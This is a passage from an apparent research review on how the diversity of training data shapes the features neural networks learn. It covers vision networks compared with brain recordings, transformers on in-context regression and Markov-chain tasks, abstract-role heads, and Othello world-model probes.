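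That last result is surprising, since a network trained only on faces has never seen staplers or chairs. The two networks may have tied on the everyday objects because every network does badly on them. In the later part of the stream, Konkle and Alvarez's original ImageNet networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variation for the rotated items, but only 32% for the everyday objects. So the tie could mean that both networks miss most of the same things.

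If diversity means breadth of subject matter, the mixtures are the more relevant result. Adding faces and scenes to the object images made little difference, even though it tripled the number of images. Training on faces alone hurt performance on one of the two tests.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, changed the training images more drastically. They trained a 300-million-weight version of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, from scratch on each of three collections of 10 million images. The first collection contained human-centred images, such as web photographs and street views, the second satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells.

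They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four. MEG measures magnetic fields around the head and is precise about timing. They used three scores:

- The encoding score is the correlation between real brain responses and the responses that a linear fit predicts from the network.
- The spatial score measures whether later layers best match brain areas further from V1.
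- The temporal score measures whether later layers best match later brain responses.

The network trained on human-centred images did significantly better than the other two on all three scores. Its encoding score was higher in every brain region Raugel and colleagues examined, including V1. But training on satellite or cell images also raised all three scores compared with no training. They suggest that very different images share enough low-level statistics for early features to begin forming. This agrees with the finding that a million crops of one photograph were enough to train a good first layer but not good later ones.

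Amount of training and network size had separate effects. Training the largest DINOv3 network, on 1.7 billion images, raised its average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09. (The average is low because it covers many voxels; the best one reached 0.45.) Among four smaller networks, the final scores were:

| Weights | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
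| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Making the network about 50 times larger therefore added 0.011 to the score, much less than training did. The extra size helped mainly in higher brain areas, which also took longer to match. The further an area was from V1, the more training the network needed to reach half its final score there (correlation 0.91). Over the whole brain, the network reached half its final score after about 2% of the training, or roughly 800 million images.

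Raugel and colleagues varied the kind of training image, which isn't the same as varying diversity. Human-centred photographs are probably more varied than pictures of cells, but nobody measured this, and a model trained on extremely varied satellite images might still score badly. The people in the scanner also saw everyday photographs, which resemble the human-centred collection much more than the other two. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the advantage.

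The relevance of training images to human life may matter separately from their diversity. *An ecologically motivated image dataset*, which introduced the ecoset collection, points out that ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 120 dog breeds but no category for humans, although several regions of the human visual system respond strongly to faces and bodies. Replacing 100 dog breeds with things people look at every day would increase both variety and relevance. Separating their effects would require human-centred collections that differ only in how many kinds of thing they show.

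### Does more than ImageNet help?

In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with human brain recordings. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of a network's "visual diet" was the most consistent influence on the match. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) add, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, that moving from the usual ImageNet-1K to the much larger ImageNet-21K did not significantly improve the match. They also report that training on ImageNet's objects gave a much better match than training only on places or only on faces.

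So moving from a narrow collection to ImageNet mattered, but adding more variety after that did not. Konkle and Alvarez also found a loss from training on faces, but little from training on scenes. The choice of test pictures might explain the disagreement, since their results for the faces network depended heavily on which pictures they used.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) used networks to predict the responses of V4 neurons in three macaque monkeys. It compared networks of the same design trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, 1.8 million photographs of places, 400 million captioned web images (CLIP) or 3.5 billion Instagram images. The ImageNet networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others.

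The ImageNet networks did best on both sets of test images. One set may have favoured them, because each image showed a single object, and ImageNet photographs usually focus on one too. A computer had rendered these objects at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. The other set contained abstract patterns produced by an optimiser, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. CLIP learns from captions and the other networks from labels, so the networks differed in more than their training images. The comparison is good evidence that a bigger and broader collection doesn't automatically match V4 better, but poor evidence about which property of ImageNet helps.

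### Dimensions that many networks share

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with the brain one dimension at a time, because a single score for a whole network can't show which of its features match the brain. They broke each layer's activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each of more than 200,000 such dimensions, they measured universality as how accurately a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict the dimension, taking the median over the other networks. They measured brain similarity as how accurately fMRI responses could predict the dimension, averaged over eight people.

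The comparison covered three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine with the same architecture but different training tasks. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a small minority were both widely shared across networks and similar to the brain. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 across the three sets. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after accounting for the tendency of the highest-variance components to score well on both.

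Almost no dimensions were both brain-like and specific to a few networks. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also shared many dimensions, because random filters respond to the same regularities in photographs, but these shared dimensions matched the brain much less well. So the brain-like dimensions depend on learning, but not on the details of the design or the task. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this kind of convergence. However, Chen and Bonner did not design any of the sets to vary the training images, so their results do not show how much the images contribute.

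### Which shared dimensions people can name

Mahner and colleagues did compare training images, and they also asked people to name what they found. Their method works on each network's pattern of similarities:

1. Show the network 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and record its activations *z* just before the output.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of photographs, *Sᵢⱼ* = exp(−‖*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart.
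3. Approximate this table of similarities as *WWᵀ*, where *W* has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its largest entries pick out photographs that the network treats as alike.
4. Pair the 50 dimensions of this network with the 50 of another network, one to one, so that the total agreement is as high as possible.

The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their columns. Suppose a dimension in one network gives three photographs the values (3, 4, 0), and a dimension in another gives them (4, 3, 0). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the agreement is 0.92. A dimension with the values (0, 0, 5) has no agreement with either. With *M* networks, the universality of dimension *k* in network *m* is its average agreement with its partners in all the others:

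universality(*m*, *k*) = (1 / (*M* − 1)) Σ cos²(*w*_{m,k}, *w*_{m′,π(k)})

Here π(*k*) is the dimension in network *m′* matched to dimension *k*. A final correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because columns without negative entries always overlap a little.

Across 162 networks, the 8,100 dimensions had scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs of the analysis on the same network typically agreed at about 0.84, well above the highest score, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from universal. The scores did not depend much on the choice of photographs. The networks ranked similarly when the analysis used pictures of objects in cluttered scenes and from odd angles, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

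The link with interpretability was much stronger. Raters saw no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by content, such as animals or food, rather than by colour or texture alone. More widely shared dimensions were also more interpretable at three earlier depths in the networks.

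This supports the idea that general features are interpretable, although "general" here means that many networks learn the same feature, whereas in CoinRun it meant that a feature worked on new levels. Raters also saw only the photographs with the highest values on each dimension, and in tests of single units, people understood a unit's weaker responses much less well.

Nameable dimensions also tended to be human-like. The more universal a network's dimensions were, the better it predicted the responses of IT neurons in two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues also split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of the human choices and the less universal half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. These differences are modest,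 but they go in the same direction for neurons and for choices. Of nine networks given extra training to match human similarity judgements, eight became more universal.

### Is there a threshold for breadth?

Mahner and colleagues looked for the cause of universality by comparing networks that differed in one respect.

| What differed | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet | Not significant |
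| Training task | 23 of one design, all trained on the Taskonomy images | Large; object and scene recognition scored highest |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 6 of each | None detected |
| Choice of web collection | 7 CLIP networks of one design | Less variation than among 7 networks chosen at random |
| Faces or objects | 4 trained with Konkle and Alvarez's method | 0.056 for faces, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

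They conclude that neither the size nor the choice of training data substantially changed universality. This fairly describes the broad collections, but the network trained on faces scored about half as high as those trained on objects. The Taskonomy networks, trained on indoor photographs, also scored low. Their averages for different groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the networks.

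Breadth might matter a great deal up to some threshold and hardly at all beyond it, with ImageNet and the web collections all past that threshold. This could reconcile these results, and it would fit both the CoinRun scores, which levelled off at the largest training sets, and the lack of benefit from ImageNet-21K. But the threshold is an inference, because none of these studies trained networks on a series of collections ranging from one kind of subject to many.

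The object-trained networks in the faces comparison scored about 0.10, less than half the overall median, even though they were trained on varied photographs of objects. Breadth evidently isn't enough for a typical score, and something else about those networks, such as the training method or the small AlexNet design, must have lowered their scores. The Taskonomy networks were all trained on the same images, yet their scores spanned a range of 0.125 depending on the task, with removing noise the lowest and classifying objects the highest. Some of their low universality may come from undemanding tasks rather than narrow images.

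The gap could also come from how the score works, without any threshold. Universality measures agreement with the other networks in the set, most of which had learned from broad collections of photographs. All the test photographs showed objects. Training on faces doesn't require a network to distinguish chairs from lamps, so its responses to them will differ from the majority's. Its low score would then reflect a mismatch with the test rather than a lack of general features. If the other networks had all learned from faces, and the test had used faces, the network trained on objects might have scored low instead.

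The evidence from faces is also weaker than it appears, because Mahner and colleagues seem to have used the networks that Konkle and Alvarez trained. If so, the two poor results for faces come from one network measured in two ways. The nested sets of photographs that would test interpretability would also be a much better test here. If there is a threshold, universality should rise and then level off as the sets become broader.

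### Eight labels instead of 1,000

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, kept the images fixed and varied the number of labels, whereas the comparisons so far varied the images. They trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs sorted into 2 to 64 classes and compared them with networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

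To make the classes, they ran the photographs through a pretrained network, such as CLIP or AlexNet, and found the principal components of its activations. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes. Splitting them at the median of the second component as well gives four, and *n* components give 2ⁿ. With eight classes, a label conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about a photograph, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 classes.

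Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in their similarity to macaque IT and to the later part of the human ventral stream. Mehta and Bonner also used about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by some 12,000 people to compare how networks and people group 1,854 kinds of object. The groupings of the networks trained on coarse classes matched people's more closely than those of the 1,000-class network and every other network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more images.

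In a control experiment, the researchers instead defined the coarse classes by the principal components of the photographs' raw pixels, which mostly capture properties such as brightness and contrast. The resulting networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. They were trained on the same varied photographs and the same number of classes as the successful networks, so variety in the images is not enough to produce a good match. A network that only has to sort pictures by brightness can ignore the objects in them, however varied. Hilton and colleagues' qualification about relevance to the task therefore applies to human alignment as well as to interpretability.

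What CLIP had learned from its captioned web images can't fully explain why the labels worked, although its labels may have carried some of that information. Labels from AlexNet, which had learned only from ImageNet, also worked. Mehta and Bonner got similar results without labels from a trained network, using classes they defined by hand from simple distinctions of meaning, and using the broad categories of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

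These results show that networks need little variety in their labels. They also suggest that networks need much more variety in their images, but the experiment could not establish this because every network was trained on the full range of ImageNet photographs. Coarse labels may work because the images are so varied. With eight classes, each contains about 160,000 photographs of very different things, and a network has to find what they have in common. If each class contained only a few kinds of object, the network might learn a separate shortcut for each kind instead. Mehta and Bonner did not test this, but it would be easy to add to their design.

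The finding fits the transfer experiments by Huh, Ramanujan and their colleagues, where coarse labels were nearly as good as fine ones for new tasks. Coarse labels seem to be better than fine ones for matching human judgements.

### Why the measures disagree

Whether coarse labels are better or merely good enough depends on how researchers measure the match. Suppose that a network and a brain area both represent two properties of an object: whether it is an animal or a tool, and whether it is red or blue. The network represents colour ten times as strongly as kind, and the brain area does the opposite. With four objects (a red animal, a blue animal, a red tool and a blue tool), the distances between pairs are:

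| The two objects differ in | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10 | 1 |
| Kind only | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 10.05 | 10.05 |

A linear fit can predict the brain area perfectly by multiplying the network's kind signal by ten and dividing its colour signal by ten. Similarity analysis does not rescale the signals, so with two pairs of each type, the rank correlation between the six distances in the network and the six in the brain area is only 0.5. Linear fits measure whether the information is present, while similarity analysis also measures how prominent it is. Prominence can mislead, because networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as how common they are in the data, as *Representation Biases* warns.

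Mehta and Bonner compared networks with brain activity using both linear fits and similarity analysis. With linear fits, networks trained on coarse labels matched the 1,000-class network, so we can be fairly confident that eight classes are enough to learn the information that the brain recordings reflect. The coarse-label networks surpassed the 1,000-class network in the similarity analysis, which was also the method used for the comparison with human judgements. Coarse labels may do better on this measure partly because they make broad distinctions more prominent. People's judgements depend heavily on broad distinctions, such as that between living and non-living things, and training on a few broad classes pushes those groups far apart.

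Mehta and Bonner ruled out one simple version of this explanation. They kept only the leading principal components of the 1,000-class network and found that its similarity to the brain did not converge with that of the coarse networks. But dropping the weaker components leaves the relative strengths of the others unchanged, so the test doesn't rule out an explanation based on differences in those strengths.

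Flexible fits create the opposite risk of making different networks look the same. Konkle and Alvarez refitted the network's units to each voxel before comparing similarities, and this greatly improved the scores of untrained networks too. In early visual areas, untrained networks were competitive with trained ones. A method that raises the scores of random weights this much could easily hide differences between image collections, so the small effect of visual diet in their study may be an underestimate. Their plain similarity analysis supports this concern, because it showed a difference that refitting had removed. In the later part of the stream, networks trained with labels matched responses to the rotated items better than networks trained without labels.

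Linear fits can also fail on new kinds of image. When Ren and Bashivan fitted a standard ImageNet network to V4 responses to natural objects, it predicted 85% of the neurons well (a correlation above 0.6) on further images of the same kind, but only 38% on the synthetic patterns. Fitting it to responses to the patterns instead improved predictions for patterns, but it then barely predicted responses to objects. The fit may therefore rely on features that happen to occur together in one kind of image.

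Qian and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by comparing only the information that matters for a decision. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's activations that best separates the two, and did the same for a monkey's V4 and IT neurons. An image's position along this direction measures how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. Correlating these positions over many images shows whether the same cars are unusually plane-like in both the network and the monkey. After a correction for noise, the correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity.

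They also tested 13 networks trained on larger collections, including ImageNet-21K and CLIP's captioned images, and these were no more similar to the monkeys. Earlier research had compared the images that networks and people get wrong, and found that larger and more varied collections make networks more human-like. Qian and colleagues argue that such comparisons are sensitive to how accurate the networks and people are, which could explain some of the conflict. For now, whether variety beyond ImageNet seems to make networks more human-like depends on the measure used. Evidence that very narrow collections do harm comes from several measures but only a handful of networks.

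## Transformers trained on small or large sets of rules and tasks

Researchers can't measure exactly how varied a collection of photographs is, so it is hard to tell whether features change gradually with diversity or at a threshold. They can avoid this problem by generating the training data from a known number of rules or tasks. If the tasks are simple enough, researchers can also work out in advance what a network that memorised them would do, and how a general solution would differ.

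Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each item in a sequence, such as a word, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, giving more weight to those whose contents match a query computed from the current position. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Trained transformers are often capable of in-context learning, which means inferring a rule from a few examples in the input and applying it to a new case without any change to the weights.

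### Two solutions to the same regression task

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers. The network saw a series of inputs **x** and targets *y* = **w** · **x** + noise, and had to predict each target from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers randomly drew a fixed list of *M* hidden vectors to use as tasks. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so a network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences.

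The best predictor for the training tasks estimates **w** as a weighted average of the list:

**ŵ**_mem = Σᵢ *pᵢ* **w**ᵢ, where *pᵢ* = exp(−*Eᵢ*/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−*Eₗ*/2σ²)

Here *Eᵢ* is the sum of squared errors of task *i*'s predictions on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A task that fits the pairs well gets nearly all the weight.

The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which makes no use of the list:

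**ŵ**_ridge = (*XᵀX* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *Xᵀ***y**

The rows of *X* are the inputs so far and **y** holds their targets. This is the ordinary least-squares fit, pulled slightly towards zero.

Suppose that **w** is a single number and that the training list contains only 1 and −1. If the true task is 1 and the first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 1, the memorising formula gives 0.999 and ridge gives 1/1.25, or 0.8. Memorising is better here because the task is on the list. If the true task is instead 2, which isn't on the list, and the first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 2, the memorising formula gives 1 and ridge gives 1.6. After ten such pairs, ridge gives 1.95, but the memorising formula still gives 1 because it can only produce a weighted average of the tasks on the list.

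### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge. To locate the boundary, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. The extra sequences made the transformers behave more like the memorising formula below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge above it.

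That is surprising, because memorising would have lowered the training loss on both sides of the threshold. Lack of exposure to each task doesn't explain it, since a standard run used 128 million sequences and the network saw each task about 3,900 times even when there were 32,768 of them.

At the threshold, the transformer was about as good as ridge on new tasks, while the memorising formula was still much worse. So the training tasks had not filled the space densely enough to make the two formulas agree. The researchers also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising formula, whereas one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

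The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, so it doubled with the dimension, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) derive a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, using a limit where the number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension.

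The threshold depends on the network and the training method as well as the data. For a smaller transformer, it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

### What longer training does

Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not change. Later experiments suggest that the general solution can be temporary. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), two-layer transformers trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorising, but those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed close to ridge.

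Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preference for memorising over ridge after *n* examples is approximately

*n* (ℓ_ridge − ℓ_mem) − (λ_mem − λ_ridge) log *n*

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the complexity by 10. After 1,000 examples the expression is 10 − 69, which favours ridge. After 10,000 it is 100 − 92, which favours memorising. Adding tasks makes the list more complex to store and brings the two losses closer together, so the switch comes later.

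This explains the temporary phase well, but not the threshold. According to the formula, memorising should always replace ridge eventually if its loss is any lower, but networks above the threshold never made that switch. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open. The networks may have had too little capacity or training, or gradient-based training might not follow the Bayesian formula closely enough.

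*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. With three fitted constants, its model accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. The model also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

They dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more general with training. In their experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks that still generalised moved closer to both the general and the memorising solutions, but approached the memorising one faster. They think these networks are likely to switch to memorising after enough training. The faster approach is weaker evidence than an actual switch would be, since a network still approaching ridge, the general solution, hasn't begun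 to lose it. In their own model, the wait before a switch can also become infinite if the two solutions make nearly identical predictions.

### A race and a capacity limit

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds with different causes. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences, each generated by one of *K* ten-state Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

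The general solution uses an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. This works for any chain. The memorising solution averages information over the whole sequence into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities.

The lower threshold was about 94 chains, and it depends on how quickly the two circuits form relative to each other. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues shifted the threshold without changing the number of chains in the data. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the current chain.

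The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Between the thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises, but above the upper one it should generalise indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how quickly the waiting time grew, and a separate extrapolation from the share of memorised chains gave about 5,000. If regression works the same way, a similar capacity limit could separate temporary from lasting ridge.

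These experiments also bear on the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis, because the researchers could understand the memorising circuit. In a network trained on 64 chains, the task vectors formed a separate cluster for each chain. When the researchers moved a vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted according to the first chain. They could recognise the chains only because they had the list of them. This makes it more plausible that CoinRun agents trained on few levels also had meaningful features that raters couldn't recognise.

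A change of solution also doesn't necessarily mean that the features have changed. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the same regression tasks with kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features instead of learning new ones. It concludes that in-context learning doesn't require feature learning. If that is right, improved performance on new tasks is poor evidence about features.

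### Number, range and kind of task

All these thresholds are numbers of tasks of a single kind, spread over the whole range of possible tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the range instead. It treats regression tasks as points on a sphere and trains transformers only on those within a certain angle of one pole. The networks could solve tasks near the opposite pole once this angle reached about 120 degrees, which covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary sphere. At smaller angles, they learned a specialised solution.

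*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that a transformer learns faster from a mixture of linear, quadratic and other regression tasks than from any one kind alone. Counting the tasks would not reveal this effect or the previous one.

### Abstract roles in ABA and ABB sequences

Regression experiments compare a network's answers with formulas. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested more directly whether diversity leads to an abstract feature. Li and Webb trained transformers from scratch on short sequences of arbitrary tokens. If we use words in place of the tokens, the right answer after "cat dog cat, sun tree" is "sun", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. After "cat dog dog, sun tree", the right answer is "tree", because the pattern is ABB.

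In a trained network, three attention heads in an early layer compared the third word with the two before it. Each head attended to the matching word and produced a signal indicating whether the third word repeated the first or the second. Li and Webb call these symbol abstraction heads. The signal was much the same whichever words were involved, and later layers used it to select one of the two words in the incomplete pattern.

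To check that the three heads recorded the pattern and not the word, the researchers swapped the heads' outputs between examples such as "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog", which have the same third word but different patterns. The swap shifted the network's answer towards the other pattern.

They then needed a measure that would work across many networks. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, giving **e**_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words, giving **e**_B. To swap the role in a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation **z** at that position to

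**z**′ = **z** − **e**_A + **e**_B

For example, with **e**_A = (2, 1) and **e**_B = (0, 3), an activation of (2.5, 1.2) becomes (0.5, 3.2). The edit shifts the activation only by the average difference between the patterns, so it preserves whatever is specific to the word. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the edited network gives exactly the answer that the other pattern requires. A high rate means one direction carries the pattern for all words and the network uses it. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a network could store the pattern in a form that this edit doesn't change.

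### Four kinds of diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. A role-biased word appears only as A or only as B during training, so the data is more diverse when a smaller share of words is role-biased.

| What varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (vocabulary of 10,000) | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
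| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 words |
| Rules (vocabulary of 100) | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Role-biased words | Near 0% when all words were biased | 98% when none were |

Varying the number of examples is the weakest test of the hypothesis because diversity and generalisation rose together, as they did in CoinRun. Networks trained on few examples fitted them but failed on new prompts.

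The vocabulary experiment kept the number of training prompts at 2 million. With 50 words, a network saw each possible opening pair about 800 times on average, so it could learn a lot about particular words and pairs. With 10,000 words, most pairs never appeared, and a network had to treat all pairs alike.

The comparison of two rules with ten is less controlled because the sequences became longer as well as more varied. The two rules were the original three-word patterns, while the ten were five-word patterns such as ABCBA. Flip rates are also safer to compare within an axis than between axes. The training curves for role bias come from networks with a vocabulary of 100, and at that size unbiased words gave flip rates of 98% in one experiment and 5% in another. The role-bias networks were trained on 5 million prompts instead of 2 million, which may explain some of the difference.

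### Accurate answers without the abstract mechanism

Role bias lets a network generalise to familiar data without learning the abstract mechanism. When every word has a fixed role and the third word is one that always plays A, the network can identify the pattern as ABA without comparing that word with any other. Networks trained this way were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts that kept the same roles, but their flip rate was near zero. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

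Networks trained with larger vocabularies handled reversed roles even when every word in training was biased toward one role. They could have memorized each word's usual role, but they didn't depend on this shortcut, probably because learning to compare words is quicker than learning the separate roles of thousands of them. In CoinRun, by contrast, adding levels left the shortcut of running right just as easy to learn. Diversity seems to help most when it makes the shortcut harder to learn.

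Small vocabularies delayed the abstract mechanism but didn't prevent it. When networks trained with 50 and 100 words reached 95% accuracy, their flip rates were 0% and 5%, respectively. The flip rates rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 words, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. The delayed change resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise, but these networks could already handle new prompts.

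This is the reverse of what happens in regression, where longer training can replace a general solution with a memorised one. The difference may arise because memorising regression tasks lowers the training loss, so training continues towards that solution. In the pattern task, comparing words already gives the right answer every time, so switching to a solution based on word statistics would not lower the loss.

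The delay also depended on the size of the network. With 50 words, a transformer with about 0.5 million weights had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, whereas the usual one, with 86 million, had a flip rate of 0% at that point. The smaller network took longer to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. For the "only if" half of the hypothesis, these results mean that longer training or a smaller network can sometimes overcome low diversity.

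### The same result without attention

To test whether detecting repeated words requires attention, which compares items with one another, Li and Webb replaced the transformer with a plain MLP, which receives all the words at once as one long vector. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the MLP reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. The rate fell with role bias, as it did in the transformer. The MLP needed about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

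They also removed features of the transformer. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they either gave each position its own MLP weights or used one attention projection instead of the usual three. Replacing the usual comparison between positions with a small learned network lowered it to about 90%.

So attention speeds up learning but isn't necessary for the mechanism, at least when the data is diverse. Architecture still matters, since network size had a large effect when the vocabulary was small. Even the plain MLP represented a word by the same vector wherever it appeared, which may make repetitions easier to detect. The MLP has no separate activations for each position, so the researchers had to edit its whole hidden state. The flips therefore show that it uses an abstract signal for the pattern, but they don't show where that signal is or how the network computes it.

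A second task gave similar results. After a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall". A comparable edit swapped the signals for "first pair" and "second pair". Its flip rate was 100% without role bias and 44% with full bias. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger vocabularies.

### From small transformers to language models

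The abstraction heads resemble some found in Llama3-70B, a large language model. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identified three stages in that model: heads that turn words into abstract roles, heads that continue the pattern of roles, and heads that look up the word for the predicted role. The small transformers developed only the heads for the first stage and applied the rule in another way. Li and Webb suspect that the other stages require more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

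People can easily state what the abstraction heads detect, so the feature is interpretable in that sense. However, as in the Sokoban study, the researchers were looking for something they had chosen in advance. They also didn't compare the networks with human behaviour or brain activity, so their findings aren't evidence that the abstract mechanism is human-like.

The thresholds are just as specific to their settings. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language model's training text into tasks or measure the diversity of those tasks. Until someone can do that, we can't use a threshold of 94 chains, 500 words or 32,768 regression tasks to judge whether a language model's training data is diverse enough.

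## Sequence models trained on game records, taxi routes and biographies

Researchers can also train transformers on sequences from a system whose rules or layout they know completely. For example, a board game's rules determine which moves can appear in its record, and a street map determines which turns a taxi can make. The transformer receives only the sequences and learns to predict the next item. Researchers then test whether it has learned features that track the board or map, which are often called a world model, and whether this depends on which games or routes were in the training data.

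### The Othello board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so a network has to compute the colours from the moves to determine which moves are legal.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained one transformer on about 112,000 championship Othello games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On unseen games, the top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship network, 0.01% for the random-games network and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised openings can't explain the low error, because removing every random game that began with one of the four possible first moves from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, raised the error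 only to 0.02%.

To test whether the networks represented the board, they trained probes to predict from one layer's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time on both networks, not much better than on an untrained one. Probes with one extra layer, applied to the best layer of each network, were wrong 9.4% of the time on the championship network and 1.7% on the random-games network, compared with about 25% on an untrained one.

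The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) probed the random-games network again, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" from that player's point of view. This brought the linear probes' error below 10%, according to Yuan and Søgaard (2025) in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. A feature can therefore look unreadable because the probe's labels don't match how the network represents it.

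Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board. They changed the activations *x* in small steps until the probe *p* reported a board *B′* that differed in one square:

*x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x*

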